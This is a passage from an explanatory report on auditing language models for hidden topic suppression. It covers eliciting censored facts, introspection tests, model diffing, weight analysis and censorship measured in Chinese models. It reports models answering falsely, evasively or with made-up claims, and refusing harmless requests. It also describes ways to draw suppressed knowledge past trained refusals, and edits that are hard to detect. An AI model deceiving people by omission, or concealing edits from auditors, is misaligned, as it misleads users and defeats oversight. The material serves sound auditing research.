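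Few-shot prompting may work for reasons unrelated to honesty, since filling the conversation with random chat also made later answers more truthful. This suggests that the models' censorship training has less effect in long conversations. An ordinary user could try asking a series of harmless questions first. Transcript completion is harder for ordinary users because it requires a service that accepts text without the usual conversation format.

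The test's questions were selected using a score that penalised false claims but ignored omissions, which limits what the test shows about omission. The score also rated refusals in the middle, so the selection favoured questions that sometimes produced falsehoods over questions that the model always refused. The fact list still measures omission on the chosen questions. Over ten ordinary answers, DeepSeek-R1 never mentioned 49.1% of the facts, and few-shot prompting cut this to 4.4%. An auditor of the library's chatbot could list arguments about the minimum wage and count how many appear with and without few-shot prompting.

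These methods might work less well on a feature edit. The Chinese models had learned to suppress facts when replying as an assistant, and transcript completion takes them out of that role. Clamping a feature affects a model's computation in any role. Adversarial prompts, for example, had almost no effect on the models edited with PISCES. If these methods reveal nothing, the auditor still can't tell whether an edit is blocking the knowledge or the model never had it.

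#### Spotting false answers

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether a censored model could recognise its own false answers. They showed the model an answer as if another system had written it and asked whether the answer was factually correct. Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of its untruthful answers and 8.3% of its truthful ones. Its average accuracy across the two groups was 86.3%, compared with 91.8% for GPT-4.1-mini on the same answers.

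The results depended heavily on the wording of the request. When the researchers instead asked the models whether their last response contained inaccurate or biased statements, the average fell to 75.3% for Qwen3-32B. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking it fell from 83.2% to 34.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because that model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

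Auditors can check a model's answers for factual errors without its weights or a second model, but this works only if an answer contains an error. If an answer about the minimum wage leaves out job losses and is otherwise true, the check should find nothing.

### Other languages and rival models

An auditor without the original model can use a substitute for comparison, such as the same model prompted in another language. Rager and Bau (2025), in *Auditing AI Bias*, asked DeepSeek-R1 about the Tiananmen Square protests in English and in Chinese, and began its reasoning for it with words about points it must not mention. The model continued with specific subjects in English, such as Falun Gong and independence for Tibet and Taiwan, but listed broad categories of government and Party misconduct in Chinese.

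The Chinese list gave the auditors a broader rule to test than the English one. But Rager and Bau give only one example in each language and say they don't fully understand how such lists relate to the model's behaviour. An unedited model can also answer differently in two languages, because its training texts differ between them.

A model that gives matching answers in different languages may still have had a concept removed. If its middle layers represent meaning in a form shared across languages, an edit there could suppress the concept in all of them. Switching languages works best for detecting edits tied to particular words, such as those EMBER makes.

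The other substitute is a model from another developer. Rager and colleagues compared refusals across several developers' models and found that the models largely agreed on illegal activities but differed sharply on politics. A refusal that only one model gives is worth a closer look. Models from the same country can also differ. According to an online summary of *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, the Chinese models GLM, MiMo and Kimi scored high for honesty on questions that Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax often answered falsely.

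Two tests can also give different impressions of the same model. Rager and colleagues found many political refusals in DeepSeek-R1-70B. Casademunt and colleagues left this distilled model out of their test because it produced far fewer falsehoods than the full DeepSeek-R1. An auditor who counted only false statements could have approved a model that refused to discuss the subject.

Comparisons with rival models are weaker evidence about omissions, because models normally leave things out, and how much they omit depends on the length of their answers and what they learned. GPT-4.1-mini mentioned on average only 82% of the reference facts in a single answer, even though all of them came from its own earlier answers.

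An auditor can allow for this by comparing several topics. Suppose the library's chatbot gives as many opposing arguments as a rival model on rent control, tariffs and road tolls, but far fewer on the minimum wage. A general habit of short answers would not explain that pattern. The rival could still have its own bias on wages, so the auditor would want several rivals, preferably with different training data. An auditor who has the original model can avoid this guesswork, for example by training a classifier to tell the two models' answers apart.

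### Word probabilities

Some services report the probability of each possible next token along with the answer, which makes small changes much easier to measure. Suppose an edit lowers the chance that an answer begins with a certain token from 30% to 20%. An auditor who sees only text needs about 290 answers each from the original and edited models to detect the drop, while one who sees the probabilities needs a single query to each model.

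Rager and colleagues used these scores to look for a hidden tendency to refuse. They gave DeepSeek-R1-70B 100 harmless requests and forced it to leave its reasoning empty. The model refused only three, so the text alone showed almost no effect. At the start of each answer, they subtracted the score for "Okay" from the score for "Sorry", a common first word in the model's refusals. This difference was on average 3.43 times as large with empty reasoning as with normal reasoning.

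The researchers conclude that skipping the reasoning makes a refusal more likely, but this follows only if "Sorry" had the higher score to begin with. The ratio of the two differences can also be above one when both are negative. Reporting the differences separately would have avoided this ambiguity.

Viewpoints are harder to measure in this way. A chatbot can bring up job losses at any point in an answer and in many wordings, so no single token's probability captures how often it does. If the service reports probabilities for text that users supply, an auditor could write a sentence about job losses and measure the probability the model assigns to it. The auditor would still need a reference for comparison, because a sentence can get a low probability just for its wording.

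### Asking the model whether someone has changed it

If models could report changes to their own activations, an auditor might not need a list of topics. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this at Anthropic by adding concept directions to the activations of several Claude models. Lindsey told each model in the prompt that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text.

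With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. None of the models in public use reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Those results depended on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 42% of 50 trials with an injection and 20% without, but only two answers suggested it had recognised the concept. An auditor should therefore expect to learn little from asking a model an open question like this.

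#### The tendency to say yes

An injection might make a model say yes to anything. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found this in Llama 3.1 8B. The model seemed to detect a strong injection at the first layer with 97.3% accuracy, after the researchers corrected for its usual preference for "no". They then made the same injections while asking questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The score for "yes" relative to "no" rose by almost the same amount in both cases, 3.19 and 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

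Lindsey had run a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in yes answers to unrelated questions. A bias toward answering yes therefore explains the apparent success of the small Llama model but not Lindsey's result. An auditor who questions an unfamiliar model would need to run this control first.

Llama did better on tasks where a general bias toward answering yes couldn't help. When Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into the model's activations on one of ten sentences and asked which sentence it was, the model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could do this only when the injection was in an early layer.

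*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding an injected sentence may require very little insight. There were nine sentences to choose from, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time. A simple probe on the activations of an untrained network with random weights found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, so an injection leaves an easily readable mark even without training. A pretrained model with 32 billion parameters answered correctly 89.6% of the time when the injection was at the first layer, but only 37.7% when it was at the seventh. Success at this task is therefore weak evidence that a model can describe other parts of its own processing.

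#### Sensing that something is unusual

A model may also detect that its state is unusual without identifying the cause. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt alone, without editing the activations. Four open-weight models often reported these as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. In an audit, a strangely worded question could therefore produce the same report as an edit.

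*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that models could detect that something unusual had happened but could not reliably identify the concept involved, and that their wrong guesses had no conceptual link to it. This matters for an auditor, who needs to know which topic someone edited.

The most discouraging result is from *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), which tested eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered activations, attention heads and SAE features, then asked the models whether anything had changed. In more than 78,000 measurements, no model told real changes from sham ones better than chance, and the pooled score was 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. A linear probe on the activations of two of the models identified real changes with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, so those activations did contain the information.

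Qwen2.5-7B, one of the eight, always gave the same answer, but its stated confidence was lower after a real change. That confidence separated real changes from sham ones with a score of 0.647. An auditor could collect such ratings with prompts, but would need ratings from the unaltered model to interpret them.

Other work suggests models can do better with help. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that injections had a negligible effect on a model's answers by default. After the model read a document explaining how it might detect them, it reported 39.9% of injections, with 0.8% false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which lightly fine-tuned models detected steering with up to 95.5% accuracy and no false alarms on concepts outside the training data. Ferrara's fine-tuned model was nearly perfect too. A developer could fine-tune a model to do this, but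 an auditor who can only send prompts can't.

### Noticing an absence

Nearly all these experiments add a concept, whereas suppression removes one. Injecting a direction v changes the activation from h to h + αv, a shift of size α whatever the text is about. Removing the direction shifts the activation only by h·v, the amount of the concept already present. If the auditor asks a general question about tampering without mentioning wages, that amount is close to zero, so the model has almost nothing to detect. Clamping a feature far below zero causes a larger shift, but if the clamp is gated, that shift also occurs only when the topic comes up.

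Lindsey's closest test to removal injected the negatives of concept directions. At a suitable strength, Opus 4.1 detected these about as often as ordinary concepts, but the words it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had no discernible pattern. Injecting a negative direction is still an addition, because it shifts the activation even if the concept was never active. Lindsey also notes that these negatives have no obvious meaning, so the experiment could not show whether a model can name a missing concept.

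Experiments that tamper with text instead of activations allow a more direct comparison. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) inserted, deleted or paraphrased one step in the written reasoning of four large open-weight models. They told each model what kind of change they had made and asked where it was. On one set of exam questions, the models found an inserted irrelevant step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but found a deleted step only a few percent of the time. Without a warning that the reasoning might have changed, the models did no better than chance at telling whether it had.

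The models may have missed deleted steps for reasons besides their absence, because paraphrased steps were just as hard to find. In a related test, the models also failed to detect an inserted step that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the reasoning, so they seem to notice changes that look out of place.

Models rarely report even an obvious disturbance accurately. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced every "the" in the answers of 19 open-weight models with an unrelated word while the models were writing. Most answers became incoherent or fixated on the odd word, and the models' predictions became less certain after each swap. Yet models reported that a word had been replaced in fewer than 0.1% of answers. When they did comment, they usually attributed the odd word to a typing error, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question. An answer about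 the minimum wage that leaves out job losses would read normally, so it would give the library's chatbot even less evidence of a change.

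## Detecting an edit with the original model or the internals

An auditor who has the original model can compare it directly with the edited one, without relying on the edited model to detect its own edit. If the library downloaded its chatbot from a public repository, for example, an auditor could compare that copy with the developer's own release.

### Telling two versions apart by their answers

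Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its unlearned version. They used four chat models, Zephyr-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B, and made each one unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They did this separately with two methods, RMU and NPO, both of which retrain the model to minimise a combined penalty:

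L = L₁ + γL₂

L₁ is high while the model keeps the unwanted knowledge, L₂ is high if it loses other abilities, and γ sets the balance.

RMU works on activations. Its L₁ is the average, over unwanted texts x, of

‖m(x) − cr‖²

Here m(x) is the activation for x at a chosen layer, r is a random list of numbers fixed in advance, and c scales r. Training therefore pushes the activations for all hazardous texts towards the same meaningless point. In Zephyr, training changed only layers 5 to 7.

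NPO, short for negative preference optimisation, works on probabilities. Let q be the probability that the retrained model assigns to an unwanted text, divided by the original model's probability for it. L₁ is then the average of

(2/β) log(1 + q^β)

where β controls how the penalty changes with q. With β = 1, the penalty starts at 1.39, when q = 1, and falls to 0.19 once the text is ten times less likely. The formula doesn't specify what the model should write instead.

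For each pair of original and unlearned models, the researchers trained a classifier on labelled answers to 2,900 hazardous questions and 2,900 general exam questions from MMLU. They tested it on 355 new questions of each kind and on prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. Another classifier used last-layer activations instead of text, or 409,600 numbers per answer for Zephyr.

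The table gives the percentage of answers that the classifiers assigned to the right version, where guessing would give 50%. Each arrow goes from the result with text to the result with activations. The last column gives NPO's lowest text result across the three kinds of prompt.

| Model | RMU, removed subject | RMU, exam questions | RMU, chat prompts | NPO, lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6 → 99.7 | 53.7 → 98.6 | 50.1 → 99.2 | 99.2 |
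| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.2 → 100 | 78.9 → 99.7 | 67.6 → 99.4 | 99.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1 → 98.6 | 76.9 → 98.3 | 65.1 → 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Yi-34B | 94.4 → 100 | 95.8 → 99.9 | 87.5 → 99.9 | 98.9 |

The NPO results are high because the method visibly damaged the models. Yi-34B's MMLU score fell from 72.4% to 41.5%, and the model answered a harmless exam question with a string of meaningless tokens. RMU lowered the same score only to 70.6%, but the edited models often wrote gibberish about the removed subject, so readers wouldn't need a classifier to spot the edit there either. The RMU results on exam questions and chat prompts are more relevant to a careful edit, because the models' answers to those read normally.

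Yi-34B, the largest model, was the easiest to recognise from ordinary answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are more detectable, but they tested only four models and used different RMU settings for each, so size may not be the only cause. Qwen2.5-14B was slightly harder to recognise than the smaller Llama.

These percentages are for single answers, but an auditor can collect many. At 67.6% accuracy per answer, a majority vote over 25 answers would be right about 97% of the time if errors were independent and equally common for both versions. More answers would not help with Zephyr on chat prompts, where the text classifier did no better than guessing.

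An auditor may not need to know which subject was removed. A classifier trained only on exam answers correctly identified which version of Yi-34B had produced 98.9% of new exam answers and 84.4% of chat answers. A classifier trained only on answers to hazardous questions was right for just 61.4% of exam answers, presumably because it had learned to detect gibberish.

#### Why activations reveal more

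RMU changes weights that process all text, including harmless text. Chen and colleagues looked at the direction in which activations varied most while the models answered exam questions. At the layers RMU had changed, the activations of the original and edited models were shifted apart along this direction, slightly in Zephyr and clearly in Yi-34B. At the last layer they overlapped, but a nonlinear method could still separate them. This explains how the activation classifier could succeed with Zephyr when the text classifier failed.

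The researchers also looked for signs of what each model had unlearned. After RMU, the entropy of Llama's next-token predictions, a measure of uncertainty, rose from 4.4 to 7.3 on hazardous questions but only from 5.6 to 5.8 on exam questions. Using four such measures, they distinguished questions on the removed subject from others with more than 70% accuracy. An auditor could use the same comparison to narrow down a list of suspect topics.

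#### What the classifiers need

The design assumes that somebody has labelled answers from an original and an edited model, and knows which unlearning method to imitate. Classifiers trained on activations from Zephyr, Qwen or Yi recognised RMU in the other models with 75% to 99% accuracy, but one trained on Llama scored only 49% to 58%. An auditor who lacks the original version of a model might therefore train a classifier on the original and edited versions of another model, if the same unlearning method was used on both models.

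Chen and colleagues did not test clamped SAE features. Their results for harmless prompts should not carry over to a gated edit, which changes nothing while the gate is shut. Their classifiers also chose only between an original model and an unlearned version. An ordinary update would also change a model, and the experiment doesn't show how a classifier would label the result.

### Marks in the weights

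An auditor with both model files can subtract one set of weights from the other. After the projection edit W′ = (I − vvᵀ)W, the difference is:

W′ − W = −v(vᵀW)

Every column of this rank-one matrix is a multiple of v, so the auditor can read the removed direction from any nonzero column. Multiplying that direction by the model's output table shows which words it promotes, as in PISCES.

This kind of edit leaves a trace in the weights that an auditor could look for with only the edited file. Since v has length one, vᵀW′ = vᵀW − vᵀW = 0, so the edited matrix's output has no component along v, whatever the text. Training would rarely produce such a direction by chance. Rounding the stored weights would make vᵀW′ close to zero rather than exactly zero, but an auditor could still look for that.

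#### Finding and reversing changed facts

Most research on such marks concerns fact edits, which replace one answer with another. ROME, a common method, adds a rank-one matrix to the weights of one layer. It could, for example, change a model's answer to "Who is the chancellor of Germany?" from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, reversed such changes without the original weights. They split the edited matrix into rank-one terms, ordered from the largest to the smallest:

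W′ = s₁a₁b₁ᵀ + s₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

Each s is the size of a term, and each a and b is a direction of length one. An edit must make the new answer very prominent to override the old one, so the researchers expected to find the edit among the largest terms. In GPT-2 XL, an older model, the largest term pointed almost exactly in the edit's direction, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. In Llama 3 8B, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several terms.

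The researchers then deleted the largest terms. Deleting 11 from GPT-2 XL restored the original next token for 94.5% of the edited facts. Deleting 15 from Llama 3 restored it for 80.0% and left the edited answer in place for 6.5%, so removing an edit was easier than recovering the original token. The best restoration rate on Qwen2.5-7B was 62.9%.

Youssef and colleagues also trained a model to name the answer that an edit had introduced. They gave it five meaningless tokens in place of a question, inserted an edited matrix, and trained other weights in the same layer until the model produced that answer. After training on 600 edited matrices, it named the edited answer for 91% to 99% of new ROME edits, depending on the model. For kinds of facts that were not in the training set, it did so for 87% to nearly 100% of edits.

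All the training edits started from the original weights, so an auditor without those weights would have to adapt the method. The method may also miss suppression, since an edit that only removes the argument about job losses may not introduce a new answer for it to find.

#### Recovering the subject from the difference

With both versions, an auditor can find out which subject an editor changed. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, start from the formula for ROME's change to the weights:

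ΔW = r(kᵀC⁻¹) ÷ (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here k is the list of numbers that the edited matrix receives for the subject, such as a person's name, and r is the change that the editor wants in the matrix's output. C records how such lists vary on ordinary text. Multiplying ΔW by C cancels C⁻¹:

ΔW·C = rkᵀ ÷ (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Every row of the result is a multiple of k. The auditor runs candidate names through the original model and checks how closely each name's list of numbers lines up with the recovered direction. Suppose that direction is (0.6, 0.8). A candidate with the list (3, 4) has a length of 5 and a dot product with the direction of 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, so its score is 5 ÷ 5 = 1, a perfect match. A candidate with the list (5, 0) scores 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6.

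Other editing methods change many facts at once. The rank of ΔW then normally equals the number of changed facts, and the researchers compare each candidate with all the recovered directions together. They recovered 93% to 100% of the edited subjects for batches of 10 to 100 edits in three models. They did much worse on large batches when they used only the two versions' output probabilities. With 100 edits to Llama 3, they recovered 99% of the subjects from the weights but between 43% and 69% from the probabilities.

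To identify which fact about a subject had changed, Sun and colleagues looked for the question on which the model's uncertainty had fallen most. The right question was among the top 20 candidates in at least 94% of cases on one dataset, but in only 55% to 90% on another. The researchers assumed that the auditor knows the editing method and has candidate lists containing the true subject and question. Such a list would be harder to draw up for arguments missing from a debate.

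Sun and colleagues suggest that policymakers and platforms consider making "edit auditability" a standard compliance requirement. Regulators or other outsiders could then check that an update makes only the correction its developer claims, and doesn't plant a backdoor or hide a malicious bias. To apply the method, these outsiders would need the weights from before and after the update. Someone with that access could also recover personal information that a developer had tried to delete. Theory and experiment also show that an editor can make some modifications very hard to detect.

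Erasing concepts can leave similar marks in image and video generators. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) reports a tool that uses a generator's released weights to identify which concepts were erased and how many. It takes seconds and doesn't generate any images.

### Comparing features

The difference between two sets of weights often has no readable structure, especially after ordinary training has changed most of them. In such cases, researchers compare what the two models compute on the same texts, which they call model diffing. According to *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), SAEs trained on a base model largely work on its fine-tuned versions too. An auditor of the library's chatbot could therefore run texts about wages through both versions and use one SAE to list the features whose strength had changed. If a feature for job losses was active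 only in the original, the auditor would have reason to test whether that concept had been removed.

A shared SAE may lack features that exist only in the changed model. Researchers can instead train a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns from both models together and separates the features they share from those found in only one. They can also retrain the original model's SAE on the changed model and track how each feature changes.

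An auditor who has only the two models' answers can still compare features by running the answers through a third model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method in which Llama 3.3 70B reads each prompt with its answer, and an SAE records which features become active. The software counts how many of each model's answers activate each feature and selects the features with the largest differences. If the original chatbot mentioned job losses in 30% of its answers about wages and the edited one never did, a feature that tracks job losses should show roughly that gap. The paper finds that simpler comparisons using language models are competitive with this method.

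### Turning activation differences into words

A list of changed features can be long, and its labels may be wrong. Some recent tools are instead designed to describe the whole difference between two models' activations.

Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that a very simple comparison can be enough. They ran 10,000 ordinary texts through a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference at a middle layer for each of the first five tokens:

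δ = average of (h after − h before)

They then translated δ into likely words. They also added multiples of δ to the activations while the model answered prompts, which exaggerated the effects of the fine-tuning. For a model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, δ translated into words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments", although the texts had nothing to do with finance. When the researchers amplified δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model included investment tips in its answer.

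Minder and colleagues tested this method, the Activation Difference Lens, on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent given its results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. But all 33 models had learned something narrow, and the researchers suspect that the clear traces come from overfitting to it. They warn that such models may not realistically represent models that received broader training.

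Natural language autoencoders describe activations in full sentences. One network turns an activation into text, a second turns the text back into an activation, and training rewards both for a close match. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied these networks to the difference between two models' activations. One test used models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word, with 20 versions of each of four open models. The prompts never mentioned the secret words, but the descriptions named the right one for most versions. The clearest evidence often came from tokens before the user's question, so an auditor would not have needed to find the right question.

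Some of this success was accidental, because the autoencoders mentioned "book" for nearly all the models, including those with other secrets. Further training on activation differences made the descriptions more specific. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the correct word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for secrets outside the training set, while wrong secret words mostly stayed below 2%. With Gemma 3 12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

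Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested four methods on three versions of Qwen2.5-7B that had been given harmful training. The table shows how well an AI agent using each method described that training, on a scale from 1 to 5. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. The agent in the last column had no access to activations but could send up to five prompts to both the original model and the trained version.

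| Hidden training | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | Language autoencoder | Prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

Each method that used activations beat prompts alone on every model, though the activation oracle only barely did on medical advice. The autoencoder did worse than it might have because its descriptions usually began with a label for the text's style, such as "blog article". The agent treated these recurring labels as the main finding and overlooked brief mentions of the harmful subject.

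Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, work from the weights instead. They use weight changes with known effects to train an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe how fine-tuning changed it. The descriptions were accurate in two proof-of-concept tests, one on hidden behaviours and the other on newly learned knowledge.

#### Describing a removal

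These experiments test for things that training added. To detect an edit that removes a concept, the auditor would probably have to reverse the subtraction, taking the original model's activation minus the edited model's. Blasi Núñez and colleagues combined activations for words in the pattern "king − man + woman" and found that the descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Removing a direction v from an activation h changes it by −(h·v)v, so the edited model's activation minus the original's contains the missing concept with a negative sign. The opposite order gives +(h·v)v, which a description is more likely to mention.

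The auditor would also need texts about the right subject, because h·v is close to zero on other texts. An auditor could detect the secret-word models before asking any question, because training had changed their activations even at that point. An edit that acts only on texts about wages would leave no such general trace.

### Concepts the model represents but doesn't mention

A probe can check for one concept without describing everything else that has changed. An auditor could train one on the original model to recognise when its activations represent job losses, then apply it at each layer of the edited model. If the probe's score stays high while the model never mentions job losses, the concept is still in the activations and something later keeps it out of the answers. A sudden drop from one layer to the next would suggest that an edit removes the concept there. If the score is low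 throughout, the concept may be gone, or the edited model may represent it in a different direction. Training a new probe on the edited model would help distinguish these two cases.

If every positive test example contains the words "job losses", a high score may show only that those words were in the input. Blasi Núñez and colleagues avoided this by using neutral prompts, so the secret words could not have come from the text. An auditor could similarly ask the model about the minimum wage without mentioning employment and record the activations just before the answer begins.

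A high score also doesn't show that anyone edited the model, because Tam found a gap between what unedited Llama 3.1 8B represents and what it outputs. A larger gap in the edited model than in the original would be useful evidence of an edit.

### Missing originals, ordinary updates and run-time edits

Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Tokens Remember* that auditors typically cannot get the original model after an edit, especially one made to comply with a legal request to delete personal data. Of the six earlier methods they compared for investigating edited or unlearned models, three need the original and two others require the tester to train further models for comparison.

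Baser and colleagues show that an auditor can sometimes do without either. They detected changed facts using only the released model and its activations, with an average F1 score of 84.2% across five models and six editing and unlearning methods. An F1 score is high only if a test finds most of the changed facts and raises few false alarms. But the auditor has to supply a question about each suspect fact, and the experiments covered changes to specific facts, not missing viewpoints. The main tests also excluded unlearning by fine-tuning.

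Even when an auditor has the original model, a difference between it and the suspect version may have an innocent cause. Developers update models to fix errors, add languages or improve their coding, and each update changes weights and activations. Heavy retraining can also make a diffing tool unusable. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Coder on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens, mostly code, and Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that the autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B reconstructed the new model's activations too poorly to be useful. The auditor should compare the suspect version with several ordinary updates of the same model to see which changes are unusual.

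Comparing the model files can't reveal a run-time edit, because the two files are identical. The same is true of ARIA, Li and colleagues' output filter. ARIA was also hard to get around, as accuracy on the hazardous cybersecurity questions stayed at or below 0.25% when the researchers tried prompt attacks and further training.

When an edit changes activations, the auditor can still use the file as the original model. Suppose the file, run with ordinary software, produces the activation (2, 1) for a question about wages, while a recording from the library's service shows (0.8, −0.6) at the same point. The difference is (−1.2, −1.6), or −2 × (0.6, 0.8), so the auditor learns that the software removed 2 units of the direction (0.6, 0.8). The comparison requires a question that triggers the edit, the same preceding text in both runs, and a recording that really comes from the service.

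## Topic suppression found in released models

Researchers made the feature edits described so far as experiments. In released models, outsiders have mostly found suppression that comes from training, and sometimes from written instructions or filters. As of December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a provider using a feature edit to remove a political topic or viewpoint. The closest case is Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic announced publicly and which strengthened a harmless concept.

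The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that no provider has removed a concept from a released model by editing its internal features, because the public would probably learn of such an edit only from an insider or the provider. Cases of suppression by other means still show the kinds of refusals, gaps and slanted answers a tester might meet.

### Chinese and Western models on the same questions

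The best-documented suppression is in Chinese models. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, and require public services to pass a security assessment before launch. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) compared four models from Chinese developers with five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics. They compiled the questions in June 2023 from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They put the questions to most of the models in 100 separate conversations.

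When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even after the researchers excluded refusals.

Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it left out the key components of the correct one. An answer about the journalist Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. The rate of completely inaccurate answers ranged from about 8% to 22% for the Chinese models, with DeepSeek highest, and from 6% to 10% for the GPT models. Some of these answers disputed the question, such as a reply that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others were evasive. One answer about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall and explained that the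 government manages the internet according to law. Others were made up, such as the claim that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, was a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

Differences in training data could explain part of the gap. Censors have removed a great deal from the Chinese internet, so a model that learned from Chinese text may never have seen some of the facts. To test this, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, which fits this explanation, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

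They also looked at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that the government allows people to discuss, and found a considerably smaller gap between the two groups. This makes a general lack of skill or money an unlikely explanation. The result is less useful for ruling out censored training data, because censors target material on sensitive subjects, and a model trained on what remains would do worst on those subjects. Casademunt and colleagues provide stronger evidence against missing data, since they drew many suppressed facts out of other Chinese models with prompts alone.

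Pan and Xu stress that their comparison doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the rules took effect and refused far less often than the other Chinese models, but its academic origins might also explain the difference. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

DeepSeek also refused a question that testers would be unlikely to include in a list of political topics. Pan and Xu had asked it for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and they suggest that it may have refused because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

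### Recognising a topic and acting on it

A model has to recognise a sensitive subject before it can treat it differently, but *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) shows that an auditor can't easily find suppression by looking for that recognition. Frank ran 24 questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, and 24 matched questions on other subjects, through nine open-weight models, eight Chinese and one from Microsoft. A linear probe on the activations separated the two sets perfectly in every model, at every layer tested.

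The perfect score is close to meaningless. Probes trained to tell food from technology, or geography from music, also scored 100% in the two models where Frank tried them. When he randomly shuffled the labels on the political questions, probes trained on them still scored 100% at nearly every layer of the model tested. Each activation in that model has 4,096 numbers, and a probe has a weight for each. With only 48 examples to fit, there are almost always weights that reproduce any set of labels.

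A better test is whether the probe works on a subject that was not in its training data. Frank trained probes on five subjects, such as Tibet and Xinjiang, and tested them on a sixth. Accuracy at the best layer of each of eight models was between 91.7% and 100%, while probes trained with shuffled labels did no better than chance. Frank chose the best layers after seeing the results, which inflates the scores of some of the models. For GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, average accuracy over the middle and later layers was 78.8%. An auditor who trains a probe to look for job losses in the library's chatbot would need the same controls.

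Even a sound probe shows only that a model recognises the subject. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini reached 97.9% in the same test, and GLM-4 answered most sensitive questions accurately. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that three Chinese-developed models correctly classified mild political criticism as not mobilising anyone 95.2% of the time, but their refusals didn't consistently follow that distinction.

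Frank calls the learned link between recognising a subject and responding to it "routing". To test it, Frank subtracted the direction for political sensitivity from the activations of four models:

h′ = h − α(h·v)v

With α = 1, the edit simply removes the direction. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, most refusals persisted at α = 2 and disappeared only at α = 8. If h·v is 2, setting α to 8 changes it to 2 − 16 = −14, so the edit pushes the activation far in the opposite direction rather than removing the concept.

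Frank concludes that the procedure removed censorship and produced accurate answers in the other three models, GLM-4, Phi-4-mini and a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The human ratings support this only weakly. Of 32 answers, those rated accurate rose from 15 to 17 and those rated partly factual from 5 to 7, while those rated evasive fell from 6 to 4. The evidence that the direction affects refusal is stronger. Subtracting it eliminated refusals, whereas subtracting a sentiment, formality or random direction changed the refusal rate by at most 8.3 percentage points.

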